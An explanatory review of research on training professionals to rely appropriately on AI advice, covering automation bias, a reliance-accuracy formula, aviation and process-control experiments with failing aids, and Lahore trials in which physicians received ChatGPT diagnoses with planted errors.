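# Training professionals to work with AI: appropriate reliance, speaking up and joint decisions

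## What the training is meant to change, and how its effect is measured

Training for work with AI prepares professionals to use AI advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, a draft legal argument or a warning that a plant is drifting outside its operating limits. In most of these jobs, the person makes the final decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinical work as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and warns that people do not always review it well.

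Much of this training is called AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, what they can do, how they fail and how to question their output. Scholars define its scope differently. Woods, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, found that no single framework fitted the 27 courses they reviewed, so they had to combine three. European Union law has its own definition, which a later section covers along with the legal duties.

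### What the courses teach and leave out

Two thirds of the 27 courses introduced AI, 48% covered its limits and risks, 44% covered ethics and law, and a third covered safe use in clinical practice and the critical appraisal of AI. Learners built a model in code in 22% of the courses but reviewed existing AI tools in only 7%. That balance is odd, because most clinicians will never build a model and many will have to judge one. Many courses were also short, with 44% lasting less than a week and 30% consisting of a single session.

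*Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs* (2026), a later review of 36 papers, found much the same content: fundamentals and terminology, clinical applications and their limits, ethics and law, and some supervised use of tools.

Neither review's topics include practice in deciding whether to accept AI advice. In a course, this would be a series of cases in which the advice is sometimes wrong, and trainees must accept or overrule it and then find out whether they chose well.

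A radiologist can know how a classifier fails and still not know what to do with the category on the screen at the end of a long list of cases. Speaking up means telling colleagues or superiors about a doubt or an error so that they can act on it. Neither review names it as a topic, though aviation has taught it for decades as part of crew resource management, which trains teams in communication, leadership and the use of everyone's information. The reviews also don't mention rules for joint decisions, in which a team combines the judgements of one or more people with that of an AI system. Such rules set out who judges first, what happens when person and machine disagree, and whose view prevails. A course on safe use may touch on any of this, but nothing in the reviews suggests that courses usually do.

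### Reliance and its errors

The training should produce appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a two-part definition, in which a person tells right advice from wrong and then acts on the difference. The second part matters at work because someone such as a junior doctor may see that the AI is wrong and still go along with it.

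Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a reader calls back a healthy woman because the software marked her scan. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency, a related problem, means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. AHRQ notes that complacency grows when systems are reliable, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one.

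Trust differs from reliance in that it is an attitude rather than a behavior. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand, but people can have to use a system they distrust, or trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on advice appropriately. Higher or lower trust among a course's graduates is therefore weak evidence about their decisions.

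### Four outcomes and one formula

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes: right advice followed, right advice rejected, wrong advice followed and wrong advice overruled. In a task with only two options, the first and last of these produce a correct decision. Hence

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that the person follows, and o is the share of wrong advice that the person overrules.

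In a hypothetical example, trainees each face 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. Before training, they follow 95% of the right advice and overrule 40% of the wrong advice, so they decide 76 + 8 = 84 cases correctly. The course teaches them how often such systems fail. Afterwards, they follow 85% of the right advice and overrule 60% of the wrong advice, so they decide 68 + 12 = 80 cases correctly. They catch four more of the AI's errors but also reject eight more correct recommendations, so their decisions are worse overall.

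| Outcome in 100 cases | Before training | After training | If only error-catching had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 | 88 |

The trainees reject twelve more pieces of advice than before. Four of those rejections correct an error and eight create one. They now make 80 correct decisions, no more than someone who accepts everything the AI proposes. If they had kept following 95% of the right advice while overruling 60% of the wrong advice, as in the last column, they would have made 88.

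Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, helps to distinguish general scepticism from better discrimination. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to a person, who accepts it if it seems sound enough to pass a threshold. General scepticism raises that threshold, so the person rejects more wrong advice but also more right advice. Better discrimination widens the gap between how sound right and wrong advice seem. On the theory's usual assumptions, this gap is about 1.4 standard deviations before the invented course and 1.3 after it, so the course has moved the trainees' threshold without making them better at telling which advice to doubt.

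The benefit of doubting an AI's advice depends on how often the AI is right. To keep overall accuracy unchanged, the gain in o, the share of wrong advice overruled, must be p/(1 − p) times the loss in a, the share of right advice followed. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases the factor is four, so a ten-point drop in a requires a forty-point rise in o. At 95% the factor is nineteen, and at 50% it is one. The formula also gives every mistake equal weight, whereas a hospital may reasonably accept some extra false alarms to find one more cancer. Someone has to make that choice openly, taking both kinds of error into account.

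Accuracy can rise even when people overrule less of an AI's wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 lay people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right in exactly 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the first, but overruled 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. The second group's accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 61.8% in the first.

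The richer display raised accuracy, but the pattern was close to what the researchers would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whatever its advice. There was no sign that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The difference in overruling across the study's four conditions was not statistically clear, so the harm is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have given them 75%.

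Two complications arise in less tidy tasks. Where there are more than two options, a person can overrule wrong advice and choose another wrong answer, so o must count only the cases that end correctly. And a person who follows right advice may have known the answer already. Many researchers therefore record a first answer before they show the advice. They then measure how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it despite wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found some form of this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Course evaluators can use the procedure to distinguish trainees who have become better at the job from those who have become better at using the AI.

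### How far wrong advice can pull an expert

The best-known figures on over-reliance among professionals come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

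*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of eleven inexperienced readers, eleven with moderate experience and five very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years. When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups chose the correct category in 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of cases. When it was wrong, they did so in 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience made much more difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong.

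These numbers show that professionals are susceptible to automation bias, but they don't measure how often it happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias in his review, but notes that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the difference includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

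Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, while the reading workload fell by 44%. An accurate tool can therefore help even if its users are prone to automation bias. A small eye-tracking study in the same review suggests that omission errors remain. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so this study, too, is better evidence of the mechanism than of its frequency.

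Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice on some tasks but not others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Each group had too few readers for this result to overturn the mammography finding, but it makes a general rule about seniority hard to state.

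### Four levels of evidence about a course

Researchers who evaluate training commonly sort their evidence by the Kirkpatrick scale. *Effects of Palliative Care Education on Healthcare Professional Students* (2026), a review from another area of medical education, describes its four levels. The first is reaction, or how much participants liked the training. The second is learning, which covers changes in attitudes, confidence, knowledge and skill. The third is behaviour, or whether people do anything differently at work. The fourth is results, which are the effects on patients, organisations or society.

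The shares a and o can measure either of the middle levels, learning or behaviour. An instructor who plants errors in practice cases and counts how many the trainees catch is testing learning. Counting the same thing in live work tests behaviour, and only this shows transfer, the use at work of what people learned in training. Woods and colleagues likewise distinguish applying AI in simulation from applying it in practice.

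Their review found much less evidence at the higher levels of evaluation. Of the 27 studies, 19 reported reactions and 21 reported attitudes or perceptions, such as confidence or willingness to use AI. Six tested knowledge or skill, two reported changed behaviour, and none reported an effect on organisations or patients. Neither behaviour study examined how graduates handled AI advice. Their learners had gone on to AI research, workplace projects or further study, and the two samples had 15 and 3 people.

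The study designs were also weak. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and most of the confidence questionnaires had not been validated beforehand. Dropout makes some of the other results hard to interpret. One online course began with 93 people and ended with 28, so the satisfaction of those who stayed is a poor guide to the course's quality. Greater confidence is also a questionable measure of success, because a trainee who feels readier to use AI may follow more of its advice, both good and bad, as the car buyers with the richer display did.

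Courses have become more ambitious since August 2024, when the review's search ended, but *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs* still found objective outcomes mainly in small specialty pilots, and little evidence of effects on behaviour or the workplace. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* (2026) describes a 56-hour course for hospital staff over eight weeks, with an evaluation meant to reach the third level. At that level, though, it refers to intentions to transfer what people had learned, and people who intend to check the machine's work may not do so on a busy shift. The trials in Lahore came closer to measuring whether people check, because they tested physicians on planted errors after 20 hours of AI training, though in written cases. All of this evidence comes from healthcare, so it does not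 establish what courses for lawyers, pilots or consultants achieve.

### What has shifted reliance in experiments

Research on reliance, by contrast, measures decisions closely but rarely studies professionals or courses. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found a positive influence on appropriate reliance in seven, a negative influence in five and no explicit effect in six.

The positive group includes second opinions, measures that lead people to put more effort into examining the advice, and cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can settle on the AI's answer. Explanations did less well overall. Those that pointed to similar examples or to the features behind a prediction had no effect, although one kind that set out the AI's reasoning as a logical deduction helped. Displays of the AI's uncertainty also had no effect. After the mammography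 experiment, Dratsch suggested remedies that included showing the system's confidence and teaching users how it reasons. Given these results, neither can be assumed to work, but the question remains open because Mishra and colleagues cite other work in which confidence and uncertainty displays helped.

The negative group includes difficult tasks and poor impressions of the system, which are conditions people work under more than things a trainer would choose. It also includes self-assessment and domain knowledge, which should worry course designers, who tend to treat both as simply good. The review gives too little detail on each experiment to tell when they do harm.

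Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most looked at single encounters, so they cannot show whether a gain lasts for a month or persists when the system changes. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. An evaluator who measured only over-reliance would have judged the invented course above a success, because its trainees went from following 60% of the wrong advice to following 40%. That evaluator would have missed the eight good recommendations the trainees rejected.

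## Operators and pilots who practised with automation that fails

Control rooms and cockpits had automated aids long before hospitals had AI. These aids raise alarms, name the fault and recommend a response. Sánchez traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Psychologists have had trainees practise with an aid that was sometimes wrong, which the AI courses leave out, and then counted the trainees' errors when the aid went wrong again. Nearly all the participants were students playing the part of an operator or a pilot, so the experiments are better evidence of how this kind of practice works than of how much it would help an experienced crew.

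### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five automatic subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits. Sometimes a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor breaks, and the operator has to notice the fault, work out its cause and order the right repair. An automated aid raises an alarm when something goes wrong and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps to take.

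The operator can check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. This is artificial, but it lets the researchers log which evidence a person looked at before acting. Two side tasks compete for the operator's attention: writing down a reading every minute, and clicking on a symbol as soon as it appears.

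In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe an experiment on missed alarms with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the instructions. In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On another day, they trained for an hour with a diagnostic aid and met ten faults. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled every fault correctly, while for the other half it raised no alarm at two of the ten. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so they could not overlook the missed alarms.

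Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis of the fourteenth.

At the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning made an omission error, meaning they did not respond before a reading had gone far outside its limits, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages fit eight out of ten students and two out of eleven. The size of the effect is very uncertain with such small groups, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

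By the thirteenth fault the gap had gone, with 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the practised group making an omission error. The warned group had by then experienced a missed alarm, and one seems to have been enough for them to catch up. The main benefit of planting failures in training is that people experience their first one safely, whereas in a chemical plant the first missed alarm may lead to an accident.

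The practised group also checked more often while the aid showed nothing wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the warned group. However, the students who caught the missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who missed it, so it is less clear how practice helped than whether it did.

### False diagnoses

Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject the aid's wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth fault. 74% of the students still ordered the repair it recommended, with almost equal shares in the two groups. Every student had already faced at least two missed alarms from the same aid, the latest just one fault earlier. Both groups had been opening about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

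This is less foolish than it looks, because the aid's diagnoses had been right about twenty times in a row, including those in training. Bahner and colleagues think it desirable that people can tell an aid's weak function from its strong one, because appropriate trust depends on it. But trust based on past performance does not protect against a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, from the same laboratory, published a companion experiment in 2008 after an early report in 2006. Some trainees experienced false diagnoses instead of missed alarms, while a control group was told only that failures might occur. The first group later cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not keep a closer watch when the aid displayed no alarm. Bahner and colleagues call the second result exploratory, but it matches what they found with missed alarms. In both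 experiments, trainees became more careful about the function that had failed but not about the other.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in the companion experiment followed a false diagnosis, compared with 75% in the experiment on missed alarms. Training can't explain the whole difference. If the companion experiment's two groups were equal in size and all its errors came from the untrained group, about 42% of that group would have erred, which is still far below 75%. Something other than practice must also have differed between the experiments, so comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between them.

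Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and how each can fail. If the Berlin pattern holds in breast screening, a course that planted only false marks would make readers more careful about marks but no better at finding unmarked cancers.

### How long one failure is remembered

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey examined how people's behaviour changes as an aid keeps working properly after a failure. Their 88 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test to take part. The experimenters again warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to cross-check each diagnosis. The aid gave half of the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one.

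Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced the early failure accepted the last false diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is barely statistically significant, and one more error in the second group would have made it non-significant. The researchers had also expected more errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five, but found no significant difference.

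In the two groups that had the longer run, changes in trust did not match changes in behaviour. Trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only after the aid had been right about twenty times, but students did not check less as their trust returned. Over two hours, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students without the early failure, and took no measurably longer to decide. Trust ratings alone would have suggested that the lesson was wearing off. The experiment lasted only one session, so it does not show whether the lesson would last until the next shift.

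Even the students without the early failure did much better than those in the missed-alarm experiment, where 74% accepted a false diagnosis. The test of manual skill may be one reason, since people who can diagnose a fault themselves can more easily see when a diagnosis does not fit. The researchers had also changed the aid so that it carried out the repair itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Neither experiment can separate these explanations. If manual skill is the reason, training people to use the aid would include teaching them to do the job without it.

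### Looking without seeing

In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that proved it wrong. Bahner and colleagues relate this to a 2001 aircrew study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who proposed that a commission error can come from failing to check, or from checking and then deciding badly.

Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, then asking what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some necessary checks. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the screen had shown one that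 was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Eleven people are too few to establish how common each cause is. But an audit of the click log would have cleared five of them, which is a problem for any employer who relies on records that staff have carried out their checks. A trainer could ask people to state what a reading shows before they accept the advice, although none of the Berlin experiments tested this.

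### Knowing that the aid is fallible

American research on simulated flying directly compared instructions, explanations and having a second person watch. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked at a simplified flight display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button each time they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives on how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

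Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44 and also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. The students with the aid followed most of its wrong directives even though they remembered the warning and underestimated the aid's reliability. When the experimenters asked how reliable it was, the average estimate was about 82%, while the true figure was 94%.

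Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so students with the aid did hardly better than the aid by itself, much as with the car buyers in the previous section. A careful student could have used the gauges and the map to correct all twelve of the aid's errors.

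### Explanations, prompts and a second crew member

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The task was the same, with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot controlled the display, and the co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The experimenters told one group of students that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group the same as the second, but first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both. For half of the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

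Only the explanation made a measurable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among those told they could verify and 3.31 among those told they must. They therefore overruled about 57% of the wrong advice, compared with 36% in the group told they could verify. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. The word on the screen had no effect on either type of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the same pattern.

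One possible reason the explanation helped only with wrong directives is that a directive gives people an occasion to check, and someone who has just learned about automation bias may remember to do so. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts a check, so people would have to keep watching the whole time. Practice with missed alarms did reduce omission errors in Berlin, which suggests that the two methods could complement each other. However, the tasks were different, and neither group of researchers directly compared practice with an explanation.

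Skitka counted errors only on the events where the aid was wrong, so the explanation may only have made students more sceptical in general. The Berlin researchers also did not report how often participants rejected correct diagnoses. All of these experiments therefore measured over-reliance but not under-reliance.

Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. This may be because people in groups often put in less effort, as Skitka notes, and because her co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. The pairs were students put together for the experiment, without the training in crew resource management that airline crews receive. The result doesn't show how a trained crew would perform, but it is a reason not to assume that a second reader is a safeguard.

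### Evidence from pilots

Skitka's team ran a parallel experiment with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, and she reports that automation bias persisted there too. All the pilots worked in two-person crews, so the experiment could not show whether they did better together than alone. Her figures on the benefit of explaining automation bias come from the students.

Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment with pilots, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), on ice building up in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, which call for different responses. A second aid also recommended a response. Pilots with either aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the information was accurate. They did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the aid even though it contradicted what they could feel in the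 aircraft's movements. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

Employers may not be able to prevent automation bias by choosing aids that inform but do not recommend. Manzey and colleagues tested three versions of the Berlin aid on 56 engineering students. One version gave only a diagnosis, one added recommended steps, and one carried out the whole repair after the operator confirmed it. Automation bias appeared with all three versions. Changing the design of an aid is therefore not a sure substitute for training people to use it.

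### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research on both problems and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Manzey also co-wrote all the papers on the Berlin experiments, and those papers describe experience of failures as an effective, or at least possible, countermeasure. Whether these statements conflict depends on what "prevented" means.

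| What people received | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on missing unannounced problems |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | None found | 18.2% missed the first one, against 80% with a warning only |
| Practice with false diagnoses (companion experiment) | More thorough checks of diagnoses | No closer watch between alarms |
| One early false diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 4.5% followed the next one, against 20.4% | Not tested |
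| Order to verify (Skitka) | None found | None found |
| Explanation of automation bias and order to verify (Skitka) | 2.59 of 6 followed, against 3.84 | None found |
| "Verify" on the screen (Skitka) | None found | None found |
| Second crew member (Skitka) | None found | None found |

Training reduced some automation bias errors in these experiments but did not eliminate them, so the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias holds only if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice with failures reduced omission errors in one experiment and commission errors in another, and Skitka's explanation cut commission errors by about a third. But some people in every trained group still made errors, and the students who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

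The claim is more convincing for simple instructions. All the Berlin participants were told that the aid could fail, yet eight out of ten people with no other preparation missed the first silent fault. Telling Skitka's students that they must verify, and reminding them on the screen each time, had no measurable effect. Her explanation of automation bias did have an effect, although it also consisted only of words. But those students started the task after a five-minute practice session, so the explanation was still fresh.

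Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The Berlin results are consistent with this if simple practice means more time with an aid that happens to work, since the warned students had an hour of that before they missed the alarm. Even well-trained people may not check the aid when they have five other things to do, so employers may find that giving them fewer things to watch at once is as important as training them.

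### Planting errors in training with AI

A trainer using this method with AI advice has to decide which errors to plant. This was easy in the Berlin simulation, because the aid had two functions and the system could break down in only a handful of ways. A language model that summarises patient records or drafts legal arguments can fail in far more ways. It may invent a fact, leave one out, or reason badly from correct facts. No course could cover every kind of failure, so if practice protects mainly against the kinds people have met, trainers would have to choose the most common or most dangerous errors. Sánchez also worries that fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely with generative models, though he notes that the studies in his review did not test this directly.

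The number of planted errors matters too. The Berlin trainees' alarm system missed two of ten faults, far more than anyone would accept from a real one. Trainees who see that many errors could come to expect them at work and reject good advice from a system that is nearly always right. By the formula in the previous section, the harm from this could soon outweigh the benefit of their extra vigilance. A course could limit this risk by telling trainees that errors are more frequent in the course than at work, and by scoring them on the correct advice they reject as well as the errors they catch.

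The order of the cases may also matter. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible. New users of a good AI system will probably have a similar experience, because most of its early advice will be right. Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that a course should instead include an error among the first few cases, before trainees get used to agreeing with the system.

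## Physicians tested after 20 hours of AI training

Most evaluations of AI courses for healthcare workers measure only satisfaction and confidence. In three randomised trials, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan instead gave written cases to physicians who had already taken an AI course. In two of the trials, some or all of the physicians received AI advice that was wrong in half the cases. Unlike the Berlin students, the participants were qualified professionals, and the aid was ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text.

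The 20-hour course covered what LLMs can do, prompt engineering (wording a request so that the model gives a useful answer) and how to evaluate the model's output critically. According to LUMS, the physicians also learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. As described, the course seems better suited to preparing physicians to work with AI than most of the courses that Woods and colleagues reviewed.

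### Diagnosis with and without ChatGPT

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in the journal Nature Health, reports a trial that randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to work with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups had conventional resources, such as PubMed, a database of medical research, and Google without its AI summaries, according to a copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient.

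For each vignette, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Experts graded the answers. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with ChatGPT averaged 71.4% and those without averaged 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time does not explain the gain.

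ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95% CI 5.5 to 17.5). On average, they would have done better by copying its answers, as would the car buyers in the first section. But LUMS reports that physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases, where copying it would have lowered their scores. Qazi says these cases involved red flags (warning signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed.

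The researchers conclude that doctors critically need AI education. Their trial did not test this, because all the participants had taken the course and the groups differed only in their access to ChatGPT.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found no measurable benefit from giving physicians access to an LLM. Sánchez gives the median scores of the 50 participants as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Lahore course might explain why physicians there gained so much more, but other differences between the trials weaken that explanation. The Lahore physicians without ChatGPT scored much lower than Goh's physicians without AI, which left more room for improvement, and those with ChatGPT only reached about the level of Goh's physicians without AI. The two trials also used different models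 and recruited from different health systems.

Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons for the lack of benefit, including that doctors may have written poor prompts and rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A course could address both problems, but Sánchez notes that their trial did not test these explanations.

### Errors in three of six cases

The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happened when the advice was wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it and use conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers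 had inserted errors into three of the six. In the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers describe the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and say that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Participants with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with clean advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% with flawed advice and 90.5% with clean advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6).

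These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups received the same correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the 14-point gap comes entirely from the other three cases, where it averages 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Among those who did, the loss on a flawed case may have been nearer 40 points.

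Both estimates are rough. They would be wrong if, for example, physicians who spotted one planted error then rejected good advice on the next case, because an average over all six cases cannot distinguish this under-reliance from over-reliance.

The main score and the top-diagnosis result also overlap more than they seem to. In the trial's first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best top diagnosis earned two points. In the version that MedPath reproduces, from when the trial was recruiting, it earned 18, while every other correct item earned at most one. Because the main score depends heavily on whether the physician named the right disease, the top-diagnosis result largely repeats it. The heavier weight is defensible, since a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than a missing supporting finding.

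Scores are hard to compare between trials. The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3%, while those who worked without ChatGPT in the earlier trial scored 42.6%. This gap doesn't show that bad advice is better than none, because the earlier trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), gave the top diagnosis only two points. The trial with planted errors had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than having no AI.

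### Whether a colleague would have misled them too

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads doctors, and that the right response depends on how well the AI performs.

The trial measured the harm done by wrong advice, but it cannot show whether automation had anything to do with that harm, because no group received the same wrong text from a person. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same flawed recommendation and telling half of them that a senior colleague wrote it. If both groups did equally badly, hospitals might do better to teach doctors how to handle second opinions in general than to teach them about LLMs.

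The distinction matters less for patients, since a missed heart attack is just as dangerous whoever suggested the wrong diagnosis. Colleagues and chatbots also differ in practical ways. Doctors learn over the years which colleague to call about a rash and which one tends to overstate things. A colleague's mistakes also affect only the patients that colleague hears about, whereas one model may make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

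The second point can be put as a sum. Let c be physicians' average score when the advice is right, f their score when it is wrong, and u their score without any advice. An AI that is right in a share p of cases raises the average if

p × c + (1 − p) × f > u, or p > (u − f) / (c − f)

In the Lahore trial, physicians' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was flawed, it was right about 62% of the time, assuming the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases where both groups received correct advice. The trial gives no figure for physicians working without AI. If they would have been right 75% of the time, the AI would have to be right in more than 46% of cases to do more good than harm. At 85%, the AI would have to be right in more than 81% of cases.

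The flawed advice in the trial was wrong half the time, a higher error rate than even that of the simulated AI in the mammography experiment. A system that was right nine times out of ten would help in both examples, even if physicians were as easily misled as those in Lahore. The researchers call for robust safeguards before widespread clinical use. Their result supports safeguards, but it does not show that doctors would be better off without the AI.

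The sum also shows that a course might add little to the average score. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, training that raised f from 62% to 80% would improve the overall score by less than two points, although the 18-point improvement is large for patients whose AI diagnosis is wrong.

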